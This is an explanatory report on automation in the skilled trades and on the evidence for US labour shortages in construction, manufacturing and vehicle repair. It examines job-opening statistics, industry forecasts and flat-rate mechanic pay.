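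Both studies can be right because they compared different things. Graetz and Michaels compared industries across countries, and lower prices can raise an industry's sales and keep its total hours of work up. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared places, and an assembler who loses a job in a car town may not find another one nearby. Even Graetz and Michaels found that the least skilled workers' share of employment fell, so neither study suggests that manual workers are safe.

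The robots in these studies mostly did work that is routine in Autor, Levy and Murnane's sense, so engineers could program the movements once and repeat them on hundreds of thousands of car bodies. Someone who maintains the plant's machines or installs pipes in a building faces a different job each time. The evidence from factories therefore applies much more to a production welder than to a welder who repairs pipes.

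### Why small manufacturers have few robots

Berger and Armstrong visited small and medium-sized American manufacturers for *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022) and found few robots. These firms often make many different parts in small batches, so they can't spread the cost of setting up a robot over a long production run. They also need someone who can program and fix the robot.

If programming a robot and building a clamp for one part cost $15,000, the set-up adds 15 cents to the cost of each part in a run of 100,000, but $300 in a run of 50. For a small firm making short runs, a machinist who can set up the next part in an hour is a better choice, even if the robot is much faster once it starts. Robots that find the joints themselves, such as ESAB's new welder, are designed to reduce this set-up cost, so small manufacturers are a good place to look for early signs that machine tool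 and welding jobs are becoming easier to automate.

Factories are still buying robots in large numbers. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, more than half of them in China, and about 4.66 million in operation. But the number per worker varies widely even among rich countries. Dutch manufacturers have 264 robots per 10,000 workers, according to TNO (2026), a Dutch research organisation, while the leading countries, including South Korea, China and Germany, have between about 400 and 1,000. TNO says Dutch manufacturers also face staff shortages and high wages. Both give firms a reason to automate, but evidently don't ensure that they will.

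### Machines in garages

The machines on sale for vehicle repair mostly inspect cars or handle their wheels. UVeye, an Israeli company, sells drive-through systems that photograph a car's underside, tyres and bodywork and use software to look for damage and leaks. These systems do part of a visual inspection, but when they detect oil under an engine, a mechanic still has to find out which seal has failed and take the engine apart to replace it.

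The American start-up RoboTire built robot arms that undo wheel nuts and remove wheels, and the chain Discount Tire tried them in Arizona. Wheels are an obvious place to start because they are easy to reach and differ little between cars. A tyre-changing robot can't replace a worn wheel bearing or trace the broken wire behind a warning light.

Diagnosis in garages is already partly automated. Since 1996, new cars sold in the United States have had a standard socket through which a cheap reader can collect fault codes. A code narrows down the problem, but the same code can come from a bad sensor, a damaged cable or a real fault in the engine, so mechanics still have to test the possibilities and then do the repair. Better software may make diagnosis much faster without reducing the time the repair takes.

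### Changing the work to suit the machine

Builders could avoid the hardest robotics problems by moving work to factories. In prefabrication, a factory makes parts such as wall panels with the pipes and cables already inside. In modular building, it makes whole rooms, which a crane stacks on site. A robot can then work on a panel that lies flat on a table, and an electrician on site only has to connect one panel to the next.

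Manufacturers can also redesign parts so that a job needs less skill, whether a person or a robot does it. Soldering a copper joint takes practice, but a push-fit connector slides onto the pipe. When an appliance fails, it is often cheaper to replace the whole circuit board than to find the bad component. Changes like these help least in old buildings, where the new part has to connect to whatever previous owners installed.

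Goolsbee and Syverson (2023), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, found that value added per US construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while productivity across the economy had risen strongly. There is little sign in these figures of the easier automation that Frey and Osborne expected prefabrication to bring.

Part of the fall could be a measurement error. The value of a wall panel made in a factory counts as manufacturing output, so a switch to prefabrication could make construction look less productive than it is. If factories had taken over much of the work, each worker on site should have been finishing more homes. But Goolsbee and Syverson also looked at physical output in housing and found that productivity was stagnant at best. Bad price statistics can't explain this result either, because physical output is measured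 without prices.

Katerra, an American start-up, raised about $2 billion to make building parts in its own factories and went bankrupt in 2021. A factory owner has to pay for machines even when builders stop ordering, while a traditional contractor can hire fewer subcontractors. Large modules are also expensive to transport, and local building rules make it harder to sell the same design everywhere. Robots have made little difference so far. In an earlier BuiltWorlds survey reported by BD+C, only 6% of respondents used prefabrication robots, compared with 35% for autonomous heavy equipment.

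Newer firms are trying again with smaller factories. Wessling mentions Reframe Systems, which wants to build entire homes in robotic "microfactories". Prefabrication has had disappointing results for fifty years, which is a good reason to doubt that it will transform construction soon, but factories had much less capable robots during that time. If it does succeed, it would threaten tradespeople's jobs on new buildings well before it affected repair work.

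### Language models as assistants

Tradespeople can already use language models for the parts of their work that involve information, such as writing quotes, looking up building rules and listing likely causes of a fault. There is little direct evidence on how many do so. ASCE (2025) reported a survey by the software company Bluebeam of 1,000 architecture, engineering and construction professionals around the world, in which only 27% used AI in their operations. The survey covered the industry as a whole, so it is weak evidence about electricians and plumbers, and AI use may have grown a lot since.

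Using a language model to draft price quotes carries the least risk, because the contractor can read the draft before sending it. Using one to answer questions about building rules is riskier. The National Electrical Code, the model for most American wiring rules, is updated every three years. States and cities adopt different editions and add their own changes, so a language model could recommend wiring that is legal in one town but not in the next. An electrician who knows the local rules will probably notice the mistake, but a beginner may not.

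Someone still has to gather the facts on site and describe them to the model, for diagnosis as well as for quotes. Cameras and sensors could supply more of this information, which would make the model more useful to people with little experience.

Whether such help lowers the skill a job needs depends on which tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automating the easy parts of an occupation makes the remaining work more expert, which tends to raise wages and reduce the number of people who can do it. Automating the difficult parts has the opposite effect. In their examples, computers took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, whose wages rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks to computers, and their wages fell while their numbers grew.

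By this logic, software that writes an electrician's bills makes the job slightly more skilled, and software that reliably finds faults makes it less skilled. Some evidence from office work suggests that AI helps beginners most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems customer support workers solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced workers became faster and better, while the best ones gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. But a support worker can type the suggested answer straight away, whereas an apprentice who learns from a model that a valve has failed still has to replace it without causing a leak.

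Robots can also take over the skilled parts of a job. Al Khafaji told IO+ that even a skilled mason finds it hard to work out where the first brick goes. If a machine prints the exact position of every wall and pipe, less experienced people can do more of the installation. David Abbink, a roboticist at Delft University of Technology, warned in the Fakti article that badly planned automation can leave people with boring leftover tasks. A trade could therefore keep most of its jobs but become less skilled, which would matter to anyone who expects years of training to be worthwhile.

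### Licences and liability

Most American states require electricians and plumbers to have a licence or to work under someone who has one, and local inspectors check much of their work. In Britain, only people on the Gas Safe Register may do paid work on gas appliances. These rules stop a company from sending an unsupervised robot to rewire a house or service a boiler, even if the robot can do the job well.

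Licensing rules are less of an obstacle to partial automation. An apprentice without a full licence can already pull cable while a licensed electrician supervises and takes responsibility for the result. If regulators let robots work in the same way, the number of electricians needed would depend on how many robots each may supervise. Requiring one electrician per robot would remove most of the savings.

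Liability raises a similar problem. If a joint made by a robot leaks inside a wall six months later, the homeowner will want compensation from the contractor, who may blame the robot's manufacturer or the company that supplied the building model. Insurers will find this risk hard to price until robots have done enough jobs to show how often they fail. Monumental avoids some of the difficulty by selling finished walls, since the builder deals with one subcontractor and needn't work out whether a person or a machine laid a crooked row.

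Licensing probably isn't the main reason robots do so little trade work today. Most US states don't license car mechanics, so garages there could use robots to replace brakes or gearboxes without a change in licensing law. Garages still employ people for these repairs because no robot on sale can do them reliably on the range of cars customers bring in.

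## Job openings and employer surveys in construction and manufacturing

Robots do little trade work, so employers still need people to wire buildings, and many say they can't find them. US construction firms and manufacturers had more unfilled jobs in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, but it is harder to tell how many of those jobs were for electricians or welders. Forecasts of millions of missing workers rest on much weaker evidence than the official counts of unfilled jobs.

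### How the official count works

For JOLTS, the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 21,000 workplaces each month, sampled at random within groups based on region, industry, size and ownership. According to the methods note in *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), employers report their openings on the last business day of the month, and their hires, quits and layoffs over the whole month. They leave out jobs they mean to fill through a temporary agency or an outside contractor. So when a general contractor can't find an electrical subcontractor, the survey doesn't count an opening, but it does count the jobs that subcontractors themselves advertise for electricians.

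The Bureau sorts openings by industry, so the construction figure includes office jobs at construction firms and leaves out many trade jobs. An electrician's job at a hospital comes under health care. A mechanic's job comes under "other services" at an independent garage and under retail at a car dealership.

The monthly figures are also noisy. According to *Job openings estimated rate and level changes* (2026), construction openings had to change by at least 91,000 between January and February for the Bureau to be 90% confident that the change was real. The estimated change was a fall of 28,000. Late replies also alter the estimates. The Bureau first put construction openings at 326,000 for July 2026 and later cut that to 299,000.

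### Construction openings in 2026

These are US job openings in thousands. The figures for February and September are first estimates, and the others include at least one revision.

| Month of 2026 | Construction | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| January | 230 | 510 |
| February | 202 | 439 |
| March | 234 | 450 |
| April | 266 | 496 |
| May | 291 | 517 |
| June | 298 | 501 |
| July | 299 | 576 |
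| August | 262 | 530 |
| September | 298 | 584 |

The January and February figures come from the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) for February, and those for July to September from its *Table 1. Job openings levels and rates by industry and region* (2026). The often-quoted June figure of 305,000 was the first estimate.

Phillips (2026) reports in *Construction's labor market turnover sped up in October* that construction job openings fell 16.5% in October to 259,000, but were still 32% higher than a year earlier. Three percent of construction jobs were unfilled.

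Contractor Magazine's *US Construction Job Openings Decline as Labor Market Churn Reaches Historic Low* (2026) wrongly described February's 202,000 openings as the lowest since the survey began in 2000. The Bureau's *Table 1. Job openings levels and rates by industry and region* (2009) shows 29,000 in April 2009, when the housing crash had stopped much of the country's building work. The mistake probably came from a remark in the same article by Anirban Basu, chief economist of the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC). Basu said that *hiring* was at its slowest rate on record, and that fewer workers were joining or leaving construction firms than in any month since the survey began.

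Openings rose after February, but comparisons with the year before depend heavily on the month. In June 2026 they were about a third higher than in June 2025, while in July they were slightly lower than a year earlier because July 2025 had an isolated spike to 305,000. The June to September average is a fairer measure than any single month, and it rose 22%, from about 237,000 in 2025 to 289,000 in 2026. *Job openings estimated rate and level changes* (2026) reports that construction openings rose by 87,000 in the year to May, just above the 86,000 needed to pass the Bureau's own test.

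Even after this rise, construction has fewer openings relative to its size than most of the economy. In September, 3.4% of construction jobs were open, compared with 4.5% of all US jobs and 5.5% in professional and business services. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services led the increase in openings in October. Taking a large number of openings as proof of a worker shortage in the trades would imply a shortage of accountants and consultants too.

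### Manufacturing

The increase in manufacturing was larger and clearer. Openings rose 50%, from 389,000 in September 2025 to 584,000 in September 2026. Over the year to May, they rose by 150,000, well above the 96,000 needed to pass the Bureau's test.

Most of the growth was in durable goods, which include machinery, metal parts, vehicles and electronics. Openings there rose from 248,000 to 403,000. *Manufacturing Job Openings Rise Sharply, Led by Durable Goods Demand*, from the National Association of Manufacturers, reports that they rose by 76,000 in July alone. Durable goods factories employ many of the country's welders and machinists, so this part of the official data best fits a shortage in those trades. But the same factories also recruit engineers, assemblers and sales staff, and the figures don't show how many of the new openings were for each.

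Manufacturers hired 300,000 people in September 2025 and 313,000 a year later, according to the Bureau's *Table 2. Hires levels and rates by industry and region, seasonally adjusted* (2026). They were advertising 50% more jobs but hired only 4% more people. Either suitable people had become harder to find at the pay on offer, or firms had become slower and choosier about hiring.

### How long a job stays open

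Dividing openings by hires gives a rough idea of how long employers take to fill a job. If firms fill ten jobs a day and each job stays open for 28 days, there will be 280 openings at any time. Working backwards,

days open = openings ÷ (hires in the month ÷ 30)

The Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2026) first estimated that construction had 305,000 openings and 323,000 hires in June 2026. At that rate, builders were filling about 10,800 jobs a day, and an opening lasted about 28 days. In June 2025 there were 224,000 openings and 350,000 hires, so an opening lasted about 19 days. Later revisions to the June 2026 figures hardly change the result.

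The same calculation for September gives these durations:

| Industry | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 18 days | 25 days |
| Manufacturing | 39 days | 56 days |
| Durable goods manufacturing | 43 days | 69 days |
| Professional and business services | 38 days | 42 days |
| Health care and social assistance | 52 days | 63 days |
| Finance and insurance | 51 days | 83 days |
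| All industries | 41 days | 42 days |

Construction firms fill their jobs faster than employers in any other industry in the table, but that alone doesn't mean they have plenty of workers to choose from. A bank with a hundred good applicants may still interview for weeks, while a builder needs someone on site by Monday. Changes within an industry are more informative, and both construction and manufacturing took noticeably longer to fill jobs than a year before, as did finance.

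Employers leave some openings unfilled and fill some jobs without advertising them, but the formula doesn't account for either. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) found that workplaces with no openings at the end of a month made about 42% of the next month's hires. Many jobs open and are filled between two counts. This is probably common in construction, where a foreman can hire someone with a phone call. The average advertised job therefore likely takes longer than 25 days to fill.

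An average can also hide a serious shortage in one trade. Suppose that builders in a city hire 90 labourers and ten electricians a month, and that a labourer's job takes ten days to fill and an electrician's takes 150. At any time there are 30 openings for labourers and 50 for electricians. The formula gives an average of 80 ÷ (100 ÷ 30), or 24 days, which looks healthy even though most of the openings are for electricians and take five months to fill.

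### Why openings rose while construction spending fell

Construction job openings rose even though construction spending was falling by June. In *Construction Job Openings Increase By 14,000 in June* (2026), published by ABC, Basu offered two possible explanations. One was that experienced workers were retiring, and firms might need several beginners to replace each of them. The other was that undocumented workers had left building sites, and firms were advertising to replace them. Elsewhere, Basu also pointed to the boom in data centres.

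Retirement is the weakest explanation for a rise in openings of a fifth in twelve months. The number of construction workers reaching retirement age was similar in 2025 and 2026. Steady retirements can keep openings high for a long time, but they can't easily raise them this quickly.

Immigration enforcement can create openings much faster. Immigrants are about a quarter of US construction workers, and many have no legal right to work. If workers leave after a raid, or stop coming because they fear one, a contractor needs replacements immediately, even with no new projects. If this explanation is right, the gaps should be largest in drywall, roofing and painting, where immigrants make up around half of the workforce or more. Enforcement should affect electricians less, since fewer are immigrants and most states require a licence.

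Data centres affect different trades. Data centre construction was 46% higher than a year earlier, according to the National Association of Home Builders in *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026). A data centre is full of power and cooling equipment, so it needs far more electrical work per dollar than a house does. A hypothetical example shows how total spending can fall while demand for electricians rises:

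| | Housing | Data centres | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first year | $900bn | $50bn | $950bn |
| Change in the second year | −$36bn | +$23bn | −$13bn |
| Share that pays for electricians | 4% | 20% | |
| Change in spending on electricians | −$1.4bn | +$4.6bn | +$3.2bn |

Here electrical contractors still can't find enough people, even though the industry is shrinking and carpenters are losing work. In Glass Magazine's *Construction Layoffs Fall to All-Time Low in August* (2026), Basu describes much the same combination of weak housing, busy data centres and a shortage of electricians and heating and cooling workers. Construction firms laid off only 99,000 people in August, the fewest since the survey began. Employers tend to keep people through a quiet month when they expect trouble rehiring.

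People changing jobs can also add openings without any increase in the amount of work. If a data centre contractor hires an electrician away from a house builder, the house builder advertises the old job and may fill it from a third firm, which then has an opening of its own. Nearly 200,000 construction workers quit in September, the most in more than three years (Phillips, 2026). Workers usually quit when they can get a better job, so this is relatively strong evidence that employers were competing for them.

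Data centres and immigration enforcement probably both contributed to the increase, in different trades. JOLTS has no figures by trade or immigration status, so it can't be used to separate their effects. Trade associations also interpreted April's figures differently. In a statement quoted by Construction Dive (2026), Basu said that contractors were "increasingly struggling to fill open positions". Macrina Wilkins of the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) called the labour market "relatively stable" and said firms were interested in hiring but cautious about costs, tariffs and interest rates.

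AGC's summary was gloomier by the autumn. Its *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026) reports that construction employment had grown by 1.3% in a year and that far fewer people with construction experience were looking for work. Hourly pay was up 4.3%, faster than in the economy as a whole. Together, low unemployment, rising pay, more quits and very few layoffs are better evidence of a shortage in parts of construction than the number of openings is.

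### What contractors report in surveys

AGC runs a yearly workforce survey with NCCER, an organisation that sets training standards for construction. In the 2025 edition, which had about 1,400 respondents, 92% of firms reported difficulty finding workers. More than half said applicants lacked the necessary skills or licence, and 45% said labour shortages had delayed projects. Immigration enforcement had affected 28% of firms in the previous six months, directly or through their subcontractors, according to their responses.

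About 3% of construction jobs are open, yet 92% of firms have trouble hiring. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of jobs and the second is a share of firms. Suppose 100 firms have 50 jobs each, and 92 of the firms have one or two jobs they can't fill, 150 in all. Then 92% of the firms have trouble hiring, but only 3% of the 5,000 jobs are open. A firm that needs one more plumber counts the same in the 92% as a firm that has lost half its crew.

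The survey also covers only firms that chose to reply, and contractors who can't find staff have more reason to do so. AGC campaigns for more public money for construction training and for more work visas, so it benefits when many firms report trouble hiring. This doesn't make the answers false, and contractors know things the JOLTS figures don't show, such as whether a project is late or whether recent applicants could read a wiring diagram.

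Contractors usually can't say how many people would apply if the job paid more. A more useful survey would ask each firm what it was offering, what it thought its competitors paid, and how many people it would want to hire at a wage 10% higher. If most firms wanted the same number of workers and still couldn't find them, that would be strong evidence of a shortage that pay alone can't quickly end.

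### Forecasts of missing workers

The largest numbers in the debate come from forecasts. Every January ABC publishes an estimate of how many workers construction must attract. It was 501,000 for 2024, 439,000 for 2025 and 349,000 for 2026. ABC produces it in roughly three steps:

1. It forecasts the growth in construction spending after inflation.
2. It converts the extra spending into jobs using the past relationship between the two, which is roughly 3,500 jobs for each extra billion dollars.
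3. It allows for the current number of openings and for workers who will retire or move to other industries.

The second step adds about 70,000 workers if spending grows by $20 billion and subtracts as many if spending falls by that amount. A modest error in the spending forecast can therefore change the result by 140,000, a large part of the total. By August, openings had gone up while spending had gone down, and ABC's own economist was trying to explain why, so the method had missed whatever was driving demand for workers in 2026.

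The method also leaves out wages, assuming that each billion dollars of building work needs the same number of people whatever they are paid. In practice, firms facing higher pay would order more prefabricated parts, buy layout robots or turn down the least profitable jobs. ABC's number is best read as the recruitment that its spending forecast would require if nothing about the industry changed, rather than a count of jobs that will stay empty.

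The usual figure for manufacturing, 1.9 million unfilled jobs by 2033, comes from *Taking Charge* (2024), by the consulting firm Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, the training arm of the National Association of Manufacturers. They estimated that manufacturers would need to fill about 3.8 million jobs over ten years, 2.8 million because of retirements and most of the rest because of growth. They warned that about half of the 3.8 million jobs could remain unfilled if manufacturers didn't get better at attracting and training people.

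The estimate of how many jobs will need filling is fairly ordinary arithmetic about an ageing workforce. The claim that half of them will stay empty is what makes this a crisis, and it can be checked against an earlier forecast. In 2015 the same two organisations forecast that manufacturers would need to fill nearly 3.5 million jobs by 2025 and that 2 million would go unfilled. In September 2025 manufacturers had 389,000 openings, less than a fifth of the 2 million forecast. They employed about 12.7 million people, up from about 12.3 million in 2015, so on the whole they had replaced everyone who left.

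This test misses some unfilled jobs. A factory that gave up looking for machinists in 2019 and sent the work abroad would have no opening in 2025, though the forecasters could fairly call that job unfilled. Nobody has counted such cases, but a forecast that can be shown wrong only by counting them is of little use to someone deciding whether to learn welding.

In an earlier forecast, from 2021, Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute predicted 2.1 million unfilled manufacturing jobs by 2030. The property company JLL has used the same number for unfilled jobs in the skilled trades. If JLL took the number from that forecast, it applied it to a different set of jobs, since manufacturing jobs include assembly, engineering and office work, and leave out nearly all electricians and plumbers who work on buildings. In that case, quoting 2.1 million alongside 1.9 million would also make an older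 and a newer result from the same forecasters look like independent estimates that agree.

Another popular claim is that 41% of construction workers will retire by 2031. It is generally credited to NCCER and dates from around the start of the decade. Official household data from the early 2020s make it hard to believe. They show that a little over a fifth of US construction workers were 55 or older, and roughly two-fifths were 45 or older. For 41% to retire within ten years, nearly everyone 45 or older would have to stop work, including people who would be only 55 or 56 in 2031.

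The 41% figure would be more plausible if it included everyone who leaves the industry. Many building workers move into other jobs or start their own businesses. Firms can win some of them back with better pay or steadier hours, but that won't work for people who have retired because of age or poor health. A forecast of retirements alone should be closer to the share of workers aged 55 and over, which is still a lot of experienced people to replace in a decade.

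### A survey that asked about facts

Weaver and Osterman (2017), in *Skill Demands and Mismatch in U.S. Manufacturing*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American factories in 2012 and 2013 and got replies from about 900, a little over a third of those they contacted. To avoid the problems of asking employers whether they face a shortage, they asked managers about core production workers, the people who make the product. Managers reported which specific skills the job needed, how many positions were vacant and how many had been vacant for at least three months.

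About three-quarters of the factories had no long-term vacancies. Most factories needed only modest skills, such as basic reading and arithmetic, though a sizeable minority needed more. Factories that required more advanced reading and mathematics were more likely to have long-term vacancies, but those that required computer skills were not, nor were high-tech factories in general. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most manufacturers can't find people able to run modern equipment.

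Asking employers about long vacancies is better than asking whether hiring is difficult, because the answer is factual and excludes ordinary turnover. It still doesn't separate a lack of machinists from pay that is too low, so if anything it overstates the shortage, which makes the low result more convincing.

The survey's age is a bigger limitation. US unemployment was close to 8% at the time, so factories could choose from many applicants. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and durable goods manufacturers took an average of 69 days to fill a job, which suggests that many more of their vacancies now last three months. The survey's category of core production workers also excludes the electricians and mechanics who maintain a factory's machines. Weaver and Osterman's results are good evidence against the claims of a general skills shortage that were common after the 2008 recession. Finding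 out whether the same is true today would require repeating the survey, ideally with separate questions about maintenance trades.

### Germany's official shortage list

Germany has what the United States lacks, an official assessment of shortages by occupation. The Federal Employment Agency scores each skilled occupation from 0 to 3 on six indicators:

- how long vacancies stay open;
- how many jobseekers there are per vacancy;
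- the occupation's unemployment rate;
- how quickly unemployed people in the occupation find work;
- how the share of foreign workers is changing;
- how fast pay is rising.

An occupation goes on the list if its six scores average 2 or more. Employers who simply pay too little therefore have a limited effect on the result, because long vacancies directly raise only one of the scores. If many electricians were unemployed and their pay was flat, the occupation would not qualify, even if firms complained of a shortage.

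Building electricians and plumbing and heating fitters are on Germany's list of shortage occupations. The list had 163 occupations for 2024, including nurses and other jobs outside the trades, down from 183 the year before as the German economy weakened. Germany trains most of its tradespeople through apprenticeships, so a large apprenticeship system evidently doesn't prevent shortages by itself. The German result makes it more believable that American electrical contractors are describing a real problem, although the two countries differ in pay, licensing and the amount of building work.

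The closest American equivalent is a Department of Labor list that lets employers skip part of the process for sponsoring foreign workers. For decades it has included only two shortage occupations, nurses and physical therapists. Other official surveys already cover unemployment and pay by occupation, but applying the German method in the US would also require vacancy figures for each trade, which JOLTS doesn't collect.

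## The case of vehicle repair technicians

There is no official count of vacancies for each trade, so Americans mostly hear about shortages from employers. In November 2025 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said on a podcast that 5,000 mechanic jobs were open, with lifts and tools ready but nobody to use them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) gave the pay as $120,000, nearly double the median US salary, in *Ford CEO says he has 5,000 open mechanic jobs with 6-figure salaries*.

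### What the 5,000 jobs pay

The jobs are at Ford's dealers, which are separate businesses, and Jalopnik's *Ford Is Having A Hard Time Filling Thousands Of $120,000 A Year* reported only that they "could pay" $120,000. A January version of the original article, *Ford CEO has 5,000 open mechanic jobs with up to 6-figure salaries* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), also softened the claim. But in May, Fortune (2026) still described the jobs as Ford's own and as paying roughly $120,000.

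Few mechanics earn that much. Newser's *Pay System Is Fueling a Shortage of Mechanics* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, gives Ford's figures for senior masters, the company's top grade of technician. They average around $67,000 after five years, and only a few reach $120,000. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automotive Service Technicians and Mechanics*, the median for US car technicians was $49,670 in May 2024, almost the same as for all workers, and only one in ten earned more than $80,850. The median at dealers was $58,580. Some dealers offer more than Ford's average. One in Virginia advertised $100,000 to $150,000 for senior masters in 2025, and $62,500 to $85,000 for ordinary technicians, according to SkillUp's *Ford Technician*.

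The number of openings is more plausible than the pay. Dealers employ 32% of the country's 805,600 car technicians, or about 258,000. If Ford's dealers employ one in eight of these, roughly Ford's share of new vehicle sales, they have about 32,000 technicians. The 5,000 openings would then leave about 13% of their technician jobs unfilled, nearly four times the rate in construction. This rough estimate is too high if many of the openings are for diesel technicians, whom the Bureau counts separately.

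Farley's national figure is much harder to believe. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate that the country is short of about 400,000 technicians, which is half the number of car technicians employed. The estimate may include other kinds of technician. The Autopian corrected an article that said Ford had 400,000 openings, when it had 6,000 at the time.

### Why projected openings are not unfilled jobs

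The Bureau expects about 70,000 openings a year for car technicians from 2024 to 2034, but employment to grow by only 33,600 over the decade. Growth therefore accounts for about 3,400 openings a year, or one in twenty. The rest arise when workers retire or move to another occupation.

Unlike JOLTS, the projection counts every position that new entrants will have to fill over a year, including those that garages fill within a day. If each position took a month to fill, about 5,800 of the 70,000 would be unfilled at any one time.

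The best-known estimates of the technician shortage nevertheless start from these projections. They come from TechForce Foundation, a charity that gives scholarships to trainee technicians. The latest edition, TechForce Foundation's *Technician Supply, Demand & Opportunity Report* (2026), uses three steps:

1. For demand, it takes the Bureau's projected openings and raises them slightly each year in line with expected employment growth.
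2. For supply, it counts the certificates and degrees that colleges award in each subject, and assumes that the trend since 2019–20 will continue until 2029.
3. It subtracts supply from demand and calls the difference unfilled positions.

The last three rows of this table come from the same report, but TechForce doesn't use them to calculate the gap.

| | Car | Diesel | Collision repair |
|---|---|---|---|
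| Median pay, May 2024 | $49,670 | $60,640 | $51,680 |
| Official projected openings a year | 70,000 | 26,500 | 14,600 |
| TechForce's demand per year | 70,865 | 26,692 | 14,671 |
| TechForce's supply per year | 50,085 | 12,681 | 6,327 |
| TechForce's gap | 20,780 | 14,011 | 8,344 |
| Hires in 2025 | 385,716 | 146,333 | 96,475 |
| Departures in 2025 | 376,961 | 144,408 | 95,125 |
| Net change in 2025 | +8,755 | +1,925 | +1,350 |

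The third step is wrong, because many technicians never earn a college certificate. TechForce says in an appendix that its supply figures leave out apprentices, people trained in the armed forces, school leavers who go straight to work in a garage and people who learn on the job. But some graduates never become technicians, and the figures count a certificate that takes less than 12 weeks the same as a degree.

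The hiring figures, from the data company Lightcast, also contradict the gap. Employers hired enough car technicians in 2025 to replace everyone who left and add 8,755 more, over twice the yearly growth that the Bureau projects. TechForce compares the net gain across all ten of its occupations, about 32,000, with 241,842 openings, but most of those openings are for replacements, and the net gain doesn't count replacement hires. Employers may still have wanted to grow faster, so there could be a shortage, but the gap can't be read as 20,780 car technician jobs that stay empty each year.

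TechForce's estimates have also changed a lot. In 2021 it forecast that demand for new technicians would exceed supply by five to one by 2025, according to the California Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Report Reveals Increasing Demand for Technicians*. In the 2026 edition, demand in car, diesel and collision repair is about twice the latest number of graduates. In the 2024 edition, TechForce estimated that 971,000 new car, diesel, collision and aviation technicians would be needed in 2025–2029, more than 700,000 of them as replacements, MotorBiscuit reported. For the same occupations and years, the 2026 figures add up to about 628,000. TechForce no longer carries over unmet demand from earlier years, which probably explains much of the fall.

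TechForce depends entirely on donations, including from companies, and reporting a large gap helps it raise money for scholarships. It also wants states to use its figures in their plans for federal training money, as it explains in *America Will Need 1.2 Million New Technicians by 2029*. The federal data it starts from are sound, so its interest in a large gap matters mainly for how it describes the result.

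A figure from the National Automobile Dealers Association has a similar problem. Marketplace's *Independent garages juggle mechanic shortage and computerized autos* (2026) reports the association's figure that 37,000 more technicians leave the occupation each year than join it. At that rate, nearly half of all car technicians would be gone in a decade, but the Bureau expects their number to grow. The association probably also compared departures with graduates.

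### How flat-rate pay works

Most dealership technicians earn a flat rate, which pays them by the job:

1. A labour guide gives each repair a number of hours. For repairs under warranty, the manufacturer decides the number.
2. When the repair is finished, the dealer credits the technician with those hours, however long the work took.
3. The technician's pay is the number of credited hours times an agreed rate.

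A mechanic can work seven to nine hours in a day and be credited with ten to twelve, according to the Department of Labor (2006). Newser reports that Ted Hummel, a senior master at a Ford dealer in Ohio, is credited with 14.6 hours for replacing an F-150 pickup's transmission but needs about five and a half. Hummel made about $160,000 in 2025, though this included extra pay for training younger colleagues, according to Carscoops' *Ford Pays This Technician $160,000 A Year*.

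The table below shows three hypothetical 40-hour weeks. Each entry gives the credited hours, with the hours worked in brackets. The transmission times come from Hummel. The 1.5 hours for a brake job comes from Torque News, and the 0.4 hours for an oil change is in the middle of the range in CBT News' *Technician Compensation Plans*. The other numbers are invented.

| | New technician | Experienced, good week | Experienced, bad week |
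|---|---|---|---|
| Oil changes | 30 jobs: 12.0 (15) | none | none |
| Brake jobs | 10 jobs: 15.0 (20) | 16 jobs: 24.0 (12) | 8 jobs: 12.0 (6) |
| Transmissions | none | 2 jobs: 29.2 (11) | 1 job: 14.6 (5.5) |
| Fault-finding and recalls | none | 6.0 (12) | 8.0 (16) |
| Waiting for work or parts | 0 (5) | 0 (5) | 0 (12.5) |
| Total credited hours | 27.0 | 59.2 | 34.6 |
| Rate per credited hour | $25 | $40 | $40 |
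| Pay for the week | $675 | $2,368 | $1,384 |
| Pay for 50 such weeks | $33,750 | $118,400 | $69,200 |

The experienced technician works equally fast in both weeks and spends the same 40 hours at the dealership. A year of good weeks would bring in nearly Farley's $120,000, while a year of bad ones would bring in about what Ford says its senior masters average. Reaching $120,000 takes both speed and a steady supply of the right jobs, and the technician controls only the speed. Russell Wickham, a technician at a Chevrolet dealer in Indiana whose best year was $89,000, told the Wall Street Journal that dealers don't mind leaving people idle because it costs them nothing. US law does require dealers to pay at least the minimum wage for idle hours, but many of their mechanics have no right to overtime pay, as the payroll company Netchex explains.

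Warranty work makes technicians' income less predictable. It can pay very well, as Hummel's transmissions do, but manufacturers often allow little time for it. A Toyota assistant manager quoted in Gale (2020) said that this could cut a flat-rate worker's pay by up to a third. Motor1 reports a mechanic's complaint about a warranty repair that pays for 0.6 hours, although just lifting the cab off the truck to begin takes at least a few hours. Becoming more skilled can also lower a technician's pay. Experienced technicians get more of the difficult jobs, and a retired master mechanic wrote in Torque News that the time they spend on diagnosis usually goes unpaid.

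Many dealers now send oil changes, brakes and tyres to a separate express department, according to Motor1's *Flat Rate Pay Is Supposed To Benefit Mechanics*. This leaves other technicians with fewer of the quick jobs that are supposed to make up for slow ones. If the experienced technician in the good week lost all 16 brake jobs and spent the time on fault-finding instead, credited hours would fall from 59.2 to 41.2, and yearly pay from $118,400 to $82,400.

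### Tools and turnover

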